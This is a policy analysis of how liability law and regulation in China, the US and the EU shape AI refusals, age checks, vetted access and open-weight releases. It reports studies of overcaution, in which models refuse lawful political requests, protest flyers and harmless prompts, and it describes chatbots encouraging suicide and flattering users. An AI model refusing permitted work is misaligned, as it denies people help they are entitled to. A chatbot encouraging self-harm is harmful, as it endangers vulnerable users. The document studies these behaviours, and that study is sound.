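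Since November 2025, Chinese providers have had a national standard to test their models against, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Under the standard, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. The test uses two banks of questions.

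| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of the bank | 500 | 500 |
| Subjects | 17 risks, including subversion, separatism and discrimination | China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, plus topics such as gender and health |
| Minimum sample | 300 | 300 |
| Passing result | At least 95% refused | At most 5% refused |

A model that refuses 16 of 300 permitted questions fails the test. American liability law has no equivalent rule against refusing too often, because people can sue over a harmful answer but can rarely sue over a refusal.

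The ceiling on refusals may not constrain providers much. A provider that assembles its own question bank can fill it with easy questions, and the test methods appear in an appendix marked "for reference." The Georgetown University center that translated the standard doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. The ceiling also applies only to questions that the government wants answered.

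### Political questions in two languages

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

DeepSeek gave answers that were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

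Censorship had removed much political material from the Chinese web before anyone trained a model on it, so the Chinese models' refusals might simply reflect what was left to learn from. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Refusals fell, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap mostly closed on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were probably not just weaker or more cautious about everything.

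The third check compared the models' release dates with the date the Measures took effect. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before then. That fits a legal explanation, but it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

The effects of law and training data are also hard to separate because the law governs the data. The national standard bars providers from training on any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy." But training data can change a model without any legal pressure on its maker. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, that further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted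 by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer almost 80% of the time. The experiment did not measure how often the model refused.

### The same petition in Canada and in China

A cleaner test changes only one detail of a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity that differ only in the place names and the word for the government. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

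Across four Chinese models, the refusal rate was 86% for requests about China, 24% for a foreign democracy and 29% for an invented place. The models also refused 42% of requests that only criticized a government, without organizing anyone. Three of the four would classify all such requests when asked, and they correctly labeled 95% of the critical ones as not mobilizing people, so they refused even though they could distinguish criticism from organizing.

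A company that faces punishment for a forbidden answer but little for a needless refusal might well make its model refuse this broadly. Liu and colleagues consider that explanation but can't rule out that the cause is training data or a side effect of other safety training.

American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern. GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash together refused 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. If the cause of that gap affected the Chinese models equally, it would account for 23 points of their 62-point gap. The remaining 39 points would reflect Chinese law and all other differences between the two groups.

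It is less clear that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful nonpolitical ones. The increase for political requests was 18 points larger in the Chinese models, but 17 of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two equal groups would have produced a difference at least that large. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that country had no effect on refusals and that Meta's Llama 3.1 also refuses political requests that show little malicious intent.

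Counting refusals can also miss much of the caution. The Chinese models sidestepped 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English without openly refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that only 12 of 646 sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply, and that most of the suppression was in the wording of the answers. According to research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's restrictions also persist in copies run outside the company's own service, so they reach users abroad through its open-weight releases.

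### Thai law in Australia

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, looked for the same effect in countries with little power over American AI companies. For its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers in Australia asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five that generally don't.

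Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king as the reason for one refusal. The Board warned that a model's account of its own behavior is unreliable, and it could not determine the cause. It suggested that companies may have weighed the "risks and liabilities," or that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

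Differences between models suggest that legal risk alone doesn't explain refusals. Osmonbekov reports that Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Cambodia's king, while Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for flyers or limericks about any country. Google makes both models and faces the same legal risk for each, so at least that difference must come from how it trained them.

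### Suits over health advice

In the United States, the clearest legal pressure on ordinary answers concerns health. About a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 200 million people, ask a health question each week, according to OpenAI data in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. Refusing 1% of them would turn away about two million people a week.

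Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung that nearly killed him. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that another man blames ChatGPT's advice for a mental health crisis.

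Winters, the Wan family and Sam Nelson's parents all accuse ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license. This claim gives providers more reason to make models refuse than an ordinary negligence claim does, because under it they could be liable for giving medical advice at all, not just for giving bad advice. Nelson's parents also rely on a California law that prohibits AI from appearing to give advice from a licensed professional, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. A provider can comply with that law by changing how the chatbot presents itself, without withholding the information.

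The Nelson suit also shows how an old refusal can become evidence against a provider. Nelson's parents say that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use and that GPT-4o gave more direct guidance, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. A plaintiff can present the older, stricter model as proof that a safer design was available. A provider that expects this argument has a reason never to relax a refusal, even one that does more harm than good.

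Refusing would not always have prevented harm. If ChatGPT had declined to discuss Winters's symptoms, he might still have stayed home. Telling him to go to an emergency room would have been better than a refusal or false reassurance. Liability can encourage that advice as well as refusals, though a provider worried about lawsuits may send many healthy people to the hospital.

### New York's bill on professional advice

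New York's Senate Bill S7263 would let users sue over chatbot advice in fields such as medicine, law and psychology if giving that advice without a license would be a crime for a person. Users could recover actual damages without proving carelessness, and the company running the chatbot could not avoid liability by disclosing that it isn't human. The bill does not cover a developer that only licenses its technology to that company. If a pharmacy ran a chatbot on a licensed model, for example, users could sue the pharmacy under the bill but not the model's developer.

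A company would normally owe nothing for a correct answer, since the user would have no damages to recover. But it can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong, so the bill would give the companies it covers the same reason to refuse as strict liability did in the worked example.

The boundary between giving information and practicing medicine or law would be hard to program. Repeating the dose on a medicine's label probably isn't practicing medicine, but working out a dose for a particular sick child might be. A similar question arises when a tenant facing eviction asks what a court notice means and then what to write in reply. A cautious company could make its model refuse all four requests, even though the tenant may have no lawyer to ask.

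### What providers changed

In October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage rules to forbid tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some journalists took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that the model's behavior had not changed. OpenAI's earlier rules had contained a similar restriction. Usage rules govern what customers may do with a model. They may help the company blame a user in court, but they don't train the model to refuse.

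OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, when it already faced several suits over users' suicides. The feature lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Guided Teen’s Drug Use* that Nelson's parents challenge the feature in their suit. OpenAI's decision to build it suggests that retreating from medicine was not the company's main response to liability.

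A 2025 study by Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that 26% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022, but only about 1% did in 2025. This doesn't prove that models refuse less, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of lawsuits has made developers more cautious overall.

Liability may still have an effect. The health suits are recent, no court has ordered OpenAI to pay damages in them, and the company might have launched its health product sooner or with fewer limits if it had faced no legal risk. But the evidence counts against the simple prediction that lawsuits make providers abandon a subject, at least one that attracts 200 million people a week.

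### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure unnecessary refusals by giving models harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, an early test, contains 250 such requests, including a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process. It also contains 200 unsafe requests, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. In the original results, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests. OR-Bench, a later and much larger test, found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

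Refusal rates in recent results depend heavily on what the models were asked. Liu and colleagues' requests were all lawful, so refusing them was usually over-refusal. The four American models refused none of 288 requests about the foreign democracy, one of 288 about the invented place and 66 of 288 about China. The average across all three would be about 8%, which is not close to the rate for any of them. A model could likewise answer programmers' questions well and still refuse parents who ask about children's medicine.

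Models may also refuse for reasons other than caution. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its refusal count includes answers in which a model said it didn't know the political figure in question. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer where older models would have refused outright, which can lower the refusal rate but still leave out the part the user needed. Doctors should therefore judge whether each answer to a medical question would have helped the patient.

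### A comparison that could isolate liability

Few studies separate the effect of liability from the effects of a company's reputation, its own policies and other regulation. The Chinese studies compare companies that differ in their training data and customers as well as in the laws they face, and the American suits came while companies were replacing their models every few months.

New York's bill would allow a better test if it became law. Researchers could write several hundred medical and legal questions and have professionals decide which ones a good chatbot should answer. They would then submit the questions through ordinary consumer accounts in New York and Pennsylvania, before and after the law took effect, using the same model version each time. If needless refusals rose from 4% to 10% in New York and from 4% to 6% in Pennsylvania, the estimated effect of the law would be four percentage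 points, because the two-point rise in Pennsylvania presumably had other causes.

If a provider applied New York's rule to the whole country, refusals would rise equally in both states and the comparison would wrongly show no effect. The researchers should include equally risky questions that the law doesn't cover, such as how to repair a car's brakes. If refusals rose nationwide for medicine and law but not for brakes, liability would be the likely reason, unless the provider had changed its policy on professional advice for another reason at the same time. The researchers should also test questions that are unsafe to answer, since a law that prevented many dangerous answers might be worth some needless refusals.

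## Whether liability restricts who may use a model

A provider worried about lawsuits can turn away the people most likely to be hurt instead of changing its model to refuse everyone. The main evidence comes from suits over teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

### Character.AI and the Garcia suit

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, that February. The day she sued, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Dataconomy's *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* (2024) reports that by mid-December, other parents had also sued, and the company was developing parental controls and better reminders of time spent on the app.

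In May 2025, Judge Conway let the product claims continue but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The company then had to prepare for a possible trial.

Five months later, on October 29, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by November 25. It limited them to two hours a day until then and launched a system for checking ages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The ban affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

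In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not public.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy that October. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's office, reports that a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer that reopened the chats to minors would be liable for new injuries. But a buyer with few assets, like the shell company in the dosing example, might take that risk.

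### Whether the suit caused the ban

Character.AI explained the ban by citing news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents, according to SiliconANGLE. It didn't mention lawsuits. A company being sued may not want to credit the plaintiffs, but American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, so Character.AI had less reason to hide the connection than it might seem.

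Other pressures were also strong. The Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about their chatbots' effects on children. The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

But the suit may have produced some of that pressure. The Illinois Attorney General's office says that several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. If the states' questions led to the ban, the suit contributed to it even if the company never feared paying damages. Pressure from the states seems the most likely explanation, but only the company's internal records could confirm it. The settlement is a less likely cause because it came more than two months after the company announced the ban, though negotiations may have started earlier.

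Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, told Nolan that the ban did not change the design features that make users emotionally dependent, and that these features affect adults too. She also worried about how teenagers would be affected by suddenly losing a chatbot they depended on. Excluding minors may cost a company less than redesigning a product whose appeal lies in those features, so liability can lead the company to restrict who may use the product even when a safer design would have helped more people.

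### OpenAI and the Raine suit

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI said the same day that it would add parental controls, and released them on September 29. In mid-September, it announced a system to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and it began introducing the system in January 2026. Users classified as minors get a more restricted version. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the error by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

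The timing suggests that the suit, or the publicity around it, at least hastened the parental controls. It is weaker evidence that either influenced the age system, which took months to introduce and also had a commercial use. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users* reports that OpenAI was planning to let adults generate erotic content. A company can't safely offer that without separating adults from children.

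The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after it had made these changes. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents. OpenAI could reduce the risk of such suits by promising less about safety, without restricting anyone's access.

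The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. A company has to learn more about its users' ages to answer that complaint.

### New York's age checks

A duty owed only to minors can affect every adult user, because a provider must work out which users are children before it can treat them differently. New York has written this into law with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill's supporters drew on both cases. New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* mentions the Character.AI settlements as background, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, cited Adam Raine's death.

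The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features." Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging suicide or telling a child to keep the conversations secret. Others are ordinary chatbot behavior, including flattery, personal opinions and using personal information the user shared more than 12 hours earlier. Despite the word "companion," the law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a continuing conversation.

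The company running the chatbot may offer these features to a New York user only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. If a chatbot flatters a 50-year-old about his poetry and the company never checked his age, the company has broken the law. Under negligence, it would owe him nothing because he suffered no harm. The attorney general can seek damages and up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not give users a right to sue.

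A company can comply in several ways, with different effects on access.

| Company's choice | Minors | Adults who pass the check | Adults who decline the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone at sign-up | Restricted version or no access | Full version | No access |
| Turn the features off until a user asks for them and passes a check | Restricted version | Full version | Restricted version |
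| Remove the features for all New York users | Restricted version | Restricted version (no check needed) | Restricted version (no check needed) |

S9051B doesn't require chatbot companies to serve minors, so a company could comply by excluding everyone under 18, including teenagers who want help with algebra. By contrast, New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalized social media feeds, bars platforms from shutting out a minor whose parents haven't consented to such a feed, as ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains.

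Once an adult passes the check, S9051B no longer bars any of the listed features for that person, even encouragement of suicide. The family of an adult who died would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

### Privacy against protection

Under S9051B, a company can't accept a user's word that they are an adult, though it can accept their word that they are a minor. Until separate rules on age checks apply, it must offer at least two ways to verify age. One must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. The company can use information from these checks only to determine age and must normally delete it immediately afterwards.

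The law also borrows New York's age-check rules for social media, which take effect on January 25, 2027. According to ZwillGen, the rules allow a method to mistake up to 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, and up to 15% of 17-year-olds. A stricter check would stop more 17-year-olds but would probably also reject more 18- and 19-year-olds. In comments on the draft rules, KGI (2025), a Georgetown University institute, warned that some methods have high error rates and asked the state to balance accuracy against people's access to the services.

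When New York was preparing those rules, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that age verification threatens everyone's speech and privacy (Tsukayama, 2024, *EFF to New York*). Adults who want to ask about abuse, their sexuality or suicidal thoughts may be especially unwilling to show a face or an ID first. Deletion rules help only if companies follow them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, which the contractor had used to review age disputes.

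A chatbot company may hold a lot of private data about its users even if it holds no IDs. In its bankruptcy, Character.AI planned to auction the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. S9051B's deletion rule covers the information used to check someone's age, but not their conversations.

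As a compromise, EPIC (2025) proposed that social media platforms turn restricted features off by default and check a user's age only when the user asks to turn them on. S9051B allows this, which would protect children about as well as a check at sign-up while letting adults use a basic chatbot anonymously. This approach would be the better choice for most services.

However, the law's list is so broad that many adults would need an age check anyway. Someone who wants a chatbot to remember a peanut allergy from last week would have to prove their age. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, also considers several categories vague. For example, it's unclear whether "great question" counts as flattery. A list limited to sexual content, simulated romance and encouragement of self-harm would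 address the most serious dangers with far fewer checks.

### Exemptions for some chatbots

Companies can also avoid these duties by persuading legislators to exempt their products. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google has helped write state chatbot bills while pushing for loopholes, and that tech companies have sought wording that would exclude some of their key products. In New York, tech and business groups opposed S9051B, but the Assembly passed it unanimously.

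The final law exempts customer-service chatbots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, as long as they can't discuss anything else. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. A pharmacy's chatbot that answers only questions about orders would be exempt, but ChatGPT and Google's Gemini would not, because they can discuss almost anything.

These narrow exemptions seem reasonable, since a chatbot that can only track a package is unlikely to become a child's confidant. An exemption for general assistants would be much harder to justify. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, so its main purpose is a poor guide to how a teenager will end up using it.

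### Business customers and terms of use

Liability can also make business customers more attractive than consumers. As in the dosing example, a hospital might pay a price that covers expected damages, but a free user would not. A business can also agree to share legal costs and take out insurance. S9051B adds to this incentive by exempting internal business tools from its age checks.

It is hard to show that liability has shifted providers toward business customers, because businesses also tend to pay more. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health for consumers and a separate product for hospitals in the same week of January 2026, so it didn't choose one group over the other. Providers distinguish between the two groups more clearly in their contracts. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft promise to cover certain copyright claims against business customers over a model's outputs, while their consumer terms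 put the risk on the user.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 2025. Two people separately answered the same questions about each service's terms, then resolved their differences with a colleague experienced with legal terms. All six services made users solely responsible for outputs and liable for them, especially if someone else complained. None accepted liability itself or explained how users could meet this responsibility. Pandit and colleagues argue that users often can't, because the provider trains the model and adds hidden instructions to each request.

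Such terms don't keep many people out, but they give a provider an argument in court. In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI said that Adam, who was 16, had misused ChatGPT, and it pointed to terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. The argument would be stronger if the company had enforced that rule.

The terms also can't bind people who never agreed to them, such as a stranger whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. The EU's product liability directive bars companies from excluding liability to injured people by contract, and S9051B voids terms that shift liability for violating it to users.

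### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Some access limits have little to do with lawsuits. In 2025, OpenAI created a program that gives vetted life-science institutions less restricted versions of some models. In February 2026, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people use its models for otherwise limited security work if they verify their identity. OpenAI adopted both programs mainly to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing the models while still helping defenders and researchers.

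Unlike age checks, which mostly protect users from a chatbot, vetting protects other people from users who would misuse it. Vetting therefore requires more information, such as a person's employer and reasons for wanting access, and may exclude a capable security researcher who works alone. It can also widen access, because without it a provider might withhold the capability from everyone.

Stronger liability could still change who passes a developer's vetting. Under the ARCH Act, a developer would have to pay for a catastrophe even if it had vetted the attacker carefully, so it might give access to only a few large institutions. Under a negligence rule, careful vetting would help the developer defend itself, but the vetting records could also help victims prove that the developer ignored warning signs about a customer.

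## Whether developers can still release open weights

Vetting users works only while a developer controls access. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including people it would have turned away, and it can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw the copies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily.

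Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A criminal who waits half a year may therefore get a model with cyber capabilities close to those of today's best closed model, without the provider's filters. Stopping one company's release may also achieve little, because another company will probably publish a similar model within months.

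### Five years of liability under the ARCH Act

Under the ARCH Act, the model bill on catastrophic harm, a frontier developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" that follows within five years. The clause covers any use of the weights and any model derived from them.

The general rule in the Future of Life Institute's bill has neither limit, and the bill leaves unclear how the two rules fit together. If the clause replaces the general rule for published weights, a developer that publishes its model is treated more leniently than one that keeps its model private. If the general rule still applies as well, the limits have almost no effect, which gives courts a reason to prefer the first reading. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model," a term the bill does not define.

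Limiting liability to foreseeable harms would protect developers less than it seems to, because people often strip the safeguards from published models and a developer could hardly claim not to have foreseen this. The limit would help mainly when the harm came from an ability that reasonable testing would have missed.

The five-year limit matters more to a company that publishes models often, since publishing one a year would leave it potentially liable for five at once. A longer period might not help victims much, because attackers will usually switch to better models well before the five years end.

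Suppose a ten-person firm removes the safeguards from a published model and reposts it. An American cloud company hosts the altered copy, and a criminal uses it to disable hospitals, killing 150 people. Under the Act, the original developer would owe damages for all the deaths. The Act would exempt the small firm and the cloud company, though the victims' families could still sue them for negligence. If the original developer were a Chinese company with no American assets, the families might win under the Act but collect nothing.

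The Act's yearly totals are also hard to apply to published weights. In the dosing example, the published copies could reach the 500-injury threshold if they were used five times as much in a year, but nobody would have a central log of the injuries.

### Stolen weights and published weights

A law that covered only stolen weights could encourage companies to publish their weights. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, recommended that Congress consider strict liability for harm that criminals cause with stolen models, but warned of this incentive because "what has been published openly can't be stolen."

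Suppose an old model still earns a company $5 million a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that thieves take it and cause $1 billion of harm. If the company were strictly liable for harm from stolen weights but not from published ones, it would expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. It could end that liability by publishing the weights, losing at most $5 million a year in income. Deleting the model would also end the liability, but publishing it would earn goodwill. The company would not have this reason to publish its newest model if that model earned billions.

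Arnold's recommendation therefore covered published weights as well as stolen ones. To protect open-source development, Congress could let developers apply for a safe harbor or limit the rule to the largest companies. The ARCH Act also covers both, but a smaller version of the problem remains if its open-weight clause replaces the general rule, because liability would then end after five years for published weights but not for stolen ones.

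### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California came close to making developers responsible for other people's versions of their models. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their "derivatives" from causing or materially enabling critical harms. These harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

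Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only after spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise, the original developer's duty continued. If criminals spent $200,000 training a published model to attack power stations, a court would ask whether the original developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. The attorney general could seek damages and, for a first violation that caused harm, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

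The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that the bill would punish the original developer for someone else's misuse. She also feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer had to be able to shut it down. Legislators had already limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled.

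Li's first point overstated the risk, since a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken that duty. But reasonable care is hard to define when anyone can remove the safeguards cheaply. A court might decide that the only careful choice was not to publish the weights, and a developer could not know that in advance. In contrast to Li, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the bill's rules reasonable but argued that AI labs should also be strictly liable for harm from the inherent dangers of unpredictable systems.

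Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller models used for risky purposes could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 creates no liability for a catastrophe itself, whether the developer's own copy of the model or someone else's altered version causes it, so victims must rely on ordinary law.

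In a letter in the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations asked for targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions on open weights. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that many safety bills are based on the mistaken assumption that one company controls a product from development to use. He writes that open-source developers recently persuaded California legislators to fix several such mistakes without giving up the bills' safety goals.

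### Europe's exemption for open-source software

The EU's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software, but only if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company's open-weight model would have to meet both conditions to be exempt.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) describes free and open-source software as software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute. Some open-weight licenses don't allow that. Meta's Llama license, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A comparison by Interoperable Europe shows that the preamble refers to openly shared source code, while the EU's AI Act expressly mentions published weights. A developer that published its weights but kept its training code secret might therefore not meet the preamble's description.

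The second condition is harder for companies to meet, because supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity. The table gives the likely results, which no court has yet confirmed.

| Release | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| A university posts a model under a fully open license | Probably |
| A nonprofit posts a model and sells nothing connected with it | Probably |
| A company posts a model for free and sells hosted access to it | Probably not |
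| A company requires personal data for the download and uses it for advertising | No |
| A pharmacy builds the university's free model into its app | The university stays exempt, but the pharmacy is liable for defects in the model |

European Commission guidance on another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, similarly treats paid enterprise editions and services that make money through free software as commercial, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to cover non-commercial open-source AI in its liability rules too (Fernandez, 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*).

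If a company's model isn't exempt, the company's liability depends largely on whether it still controls the model. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. A model's maker may escape liability for a defect that someone else introduced, but only if it proves that the change happened outside its control (Bertuzzi, 2024, *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*). A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as control.

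A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as a manufacturer too. But unless product safety rules define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. A careful developer that listed the removal of safeguards among its risks could therefore find it harder to shift liability to the firm that removed them. The developer could still argue that its model was safe when published, but the victim would answer that the model was already defective because anyone could remove its safeguards.

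### Whether openness deserves special treatment

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), David Atkinson argues that open-source models should be subject to the same rules as closed ones. Atkinson was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, until January 2025. He sees little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones, or that they weaken the largest technology companies. Some people use open models to make sexual images of children or of adults who never consented. Atkinson would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

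Many of Atkinson's examples concern how developers build models, such as by copying pirated books or breaking websites' terms of service. They are good reasons to apply ordinary copyright and contract law to open models, but they don't show who should pay when an altered copy of a model injures someone.

The strongest arguments for special treatment of open weights concern research and privacy. A scientist can repeat an experiment on the same copy of an open model years later, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted one. Researchers can study the weights to learn how a model works, and a hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Atkinson acknowledges most of these benefits but doesn't think they justify an exemption.

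Whether open weights increase competition is harder to judge. Start-ups can build on published weights and skip the most expensive stage of training. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that many companies can host the same open model, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. This benefits customers, but training the original model is still expensive, so a few large developers may keep their lead.

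Low prices also leave the developer with little of the value its model creates, which is when strict liability most discourages useful activity. That supports a subsidy or a negligence rule, under which a careless developer would still have to compensate victims. A full exemption is harder to justify, because a person injured by a defective model suffers the same harm whether or not its weights are public.

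Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for an open internet, proposed a compromise to NTIA that would let developers of open models submit them for testing before release (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024, *Comments of Public Knowledge*). If a model passed, its developer would face the lenient rules that apply to ordinary software, whose makers usually disclaim liability in their licenses. Developers who skipped the test would be strictly liable for all reasonably foreseeable harm.

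A safe harbor for certified models would give developers more certainty than SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. But testing only the original model would miss the main danger if users could remove its safeguards after release. Certifiers would have to fine-tune the model as an attacker might and test the result, and the most capable models might then fail. Small developers would also face a severe penalty for skipping the test, since a student who posted an uncertified model would be strictly liable even for minor injuries. The ARCH Act, by contrast, would apply only to frontier developers and catastrophes.

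### Researchers and the sites that host models

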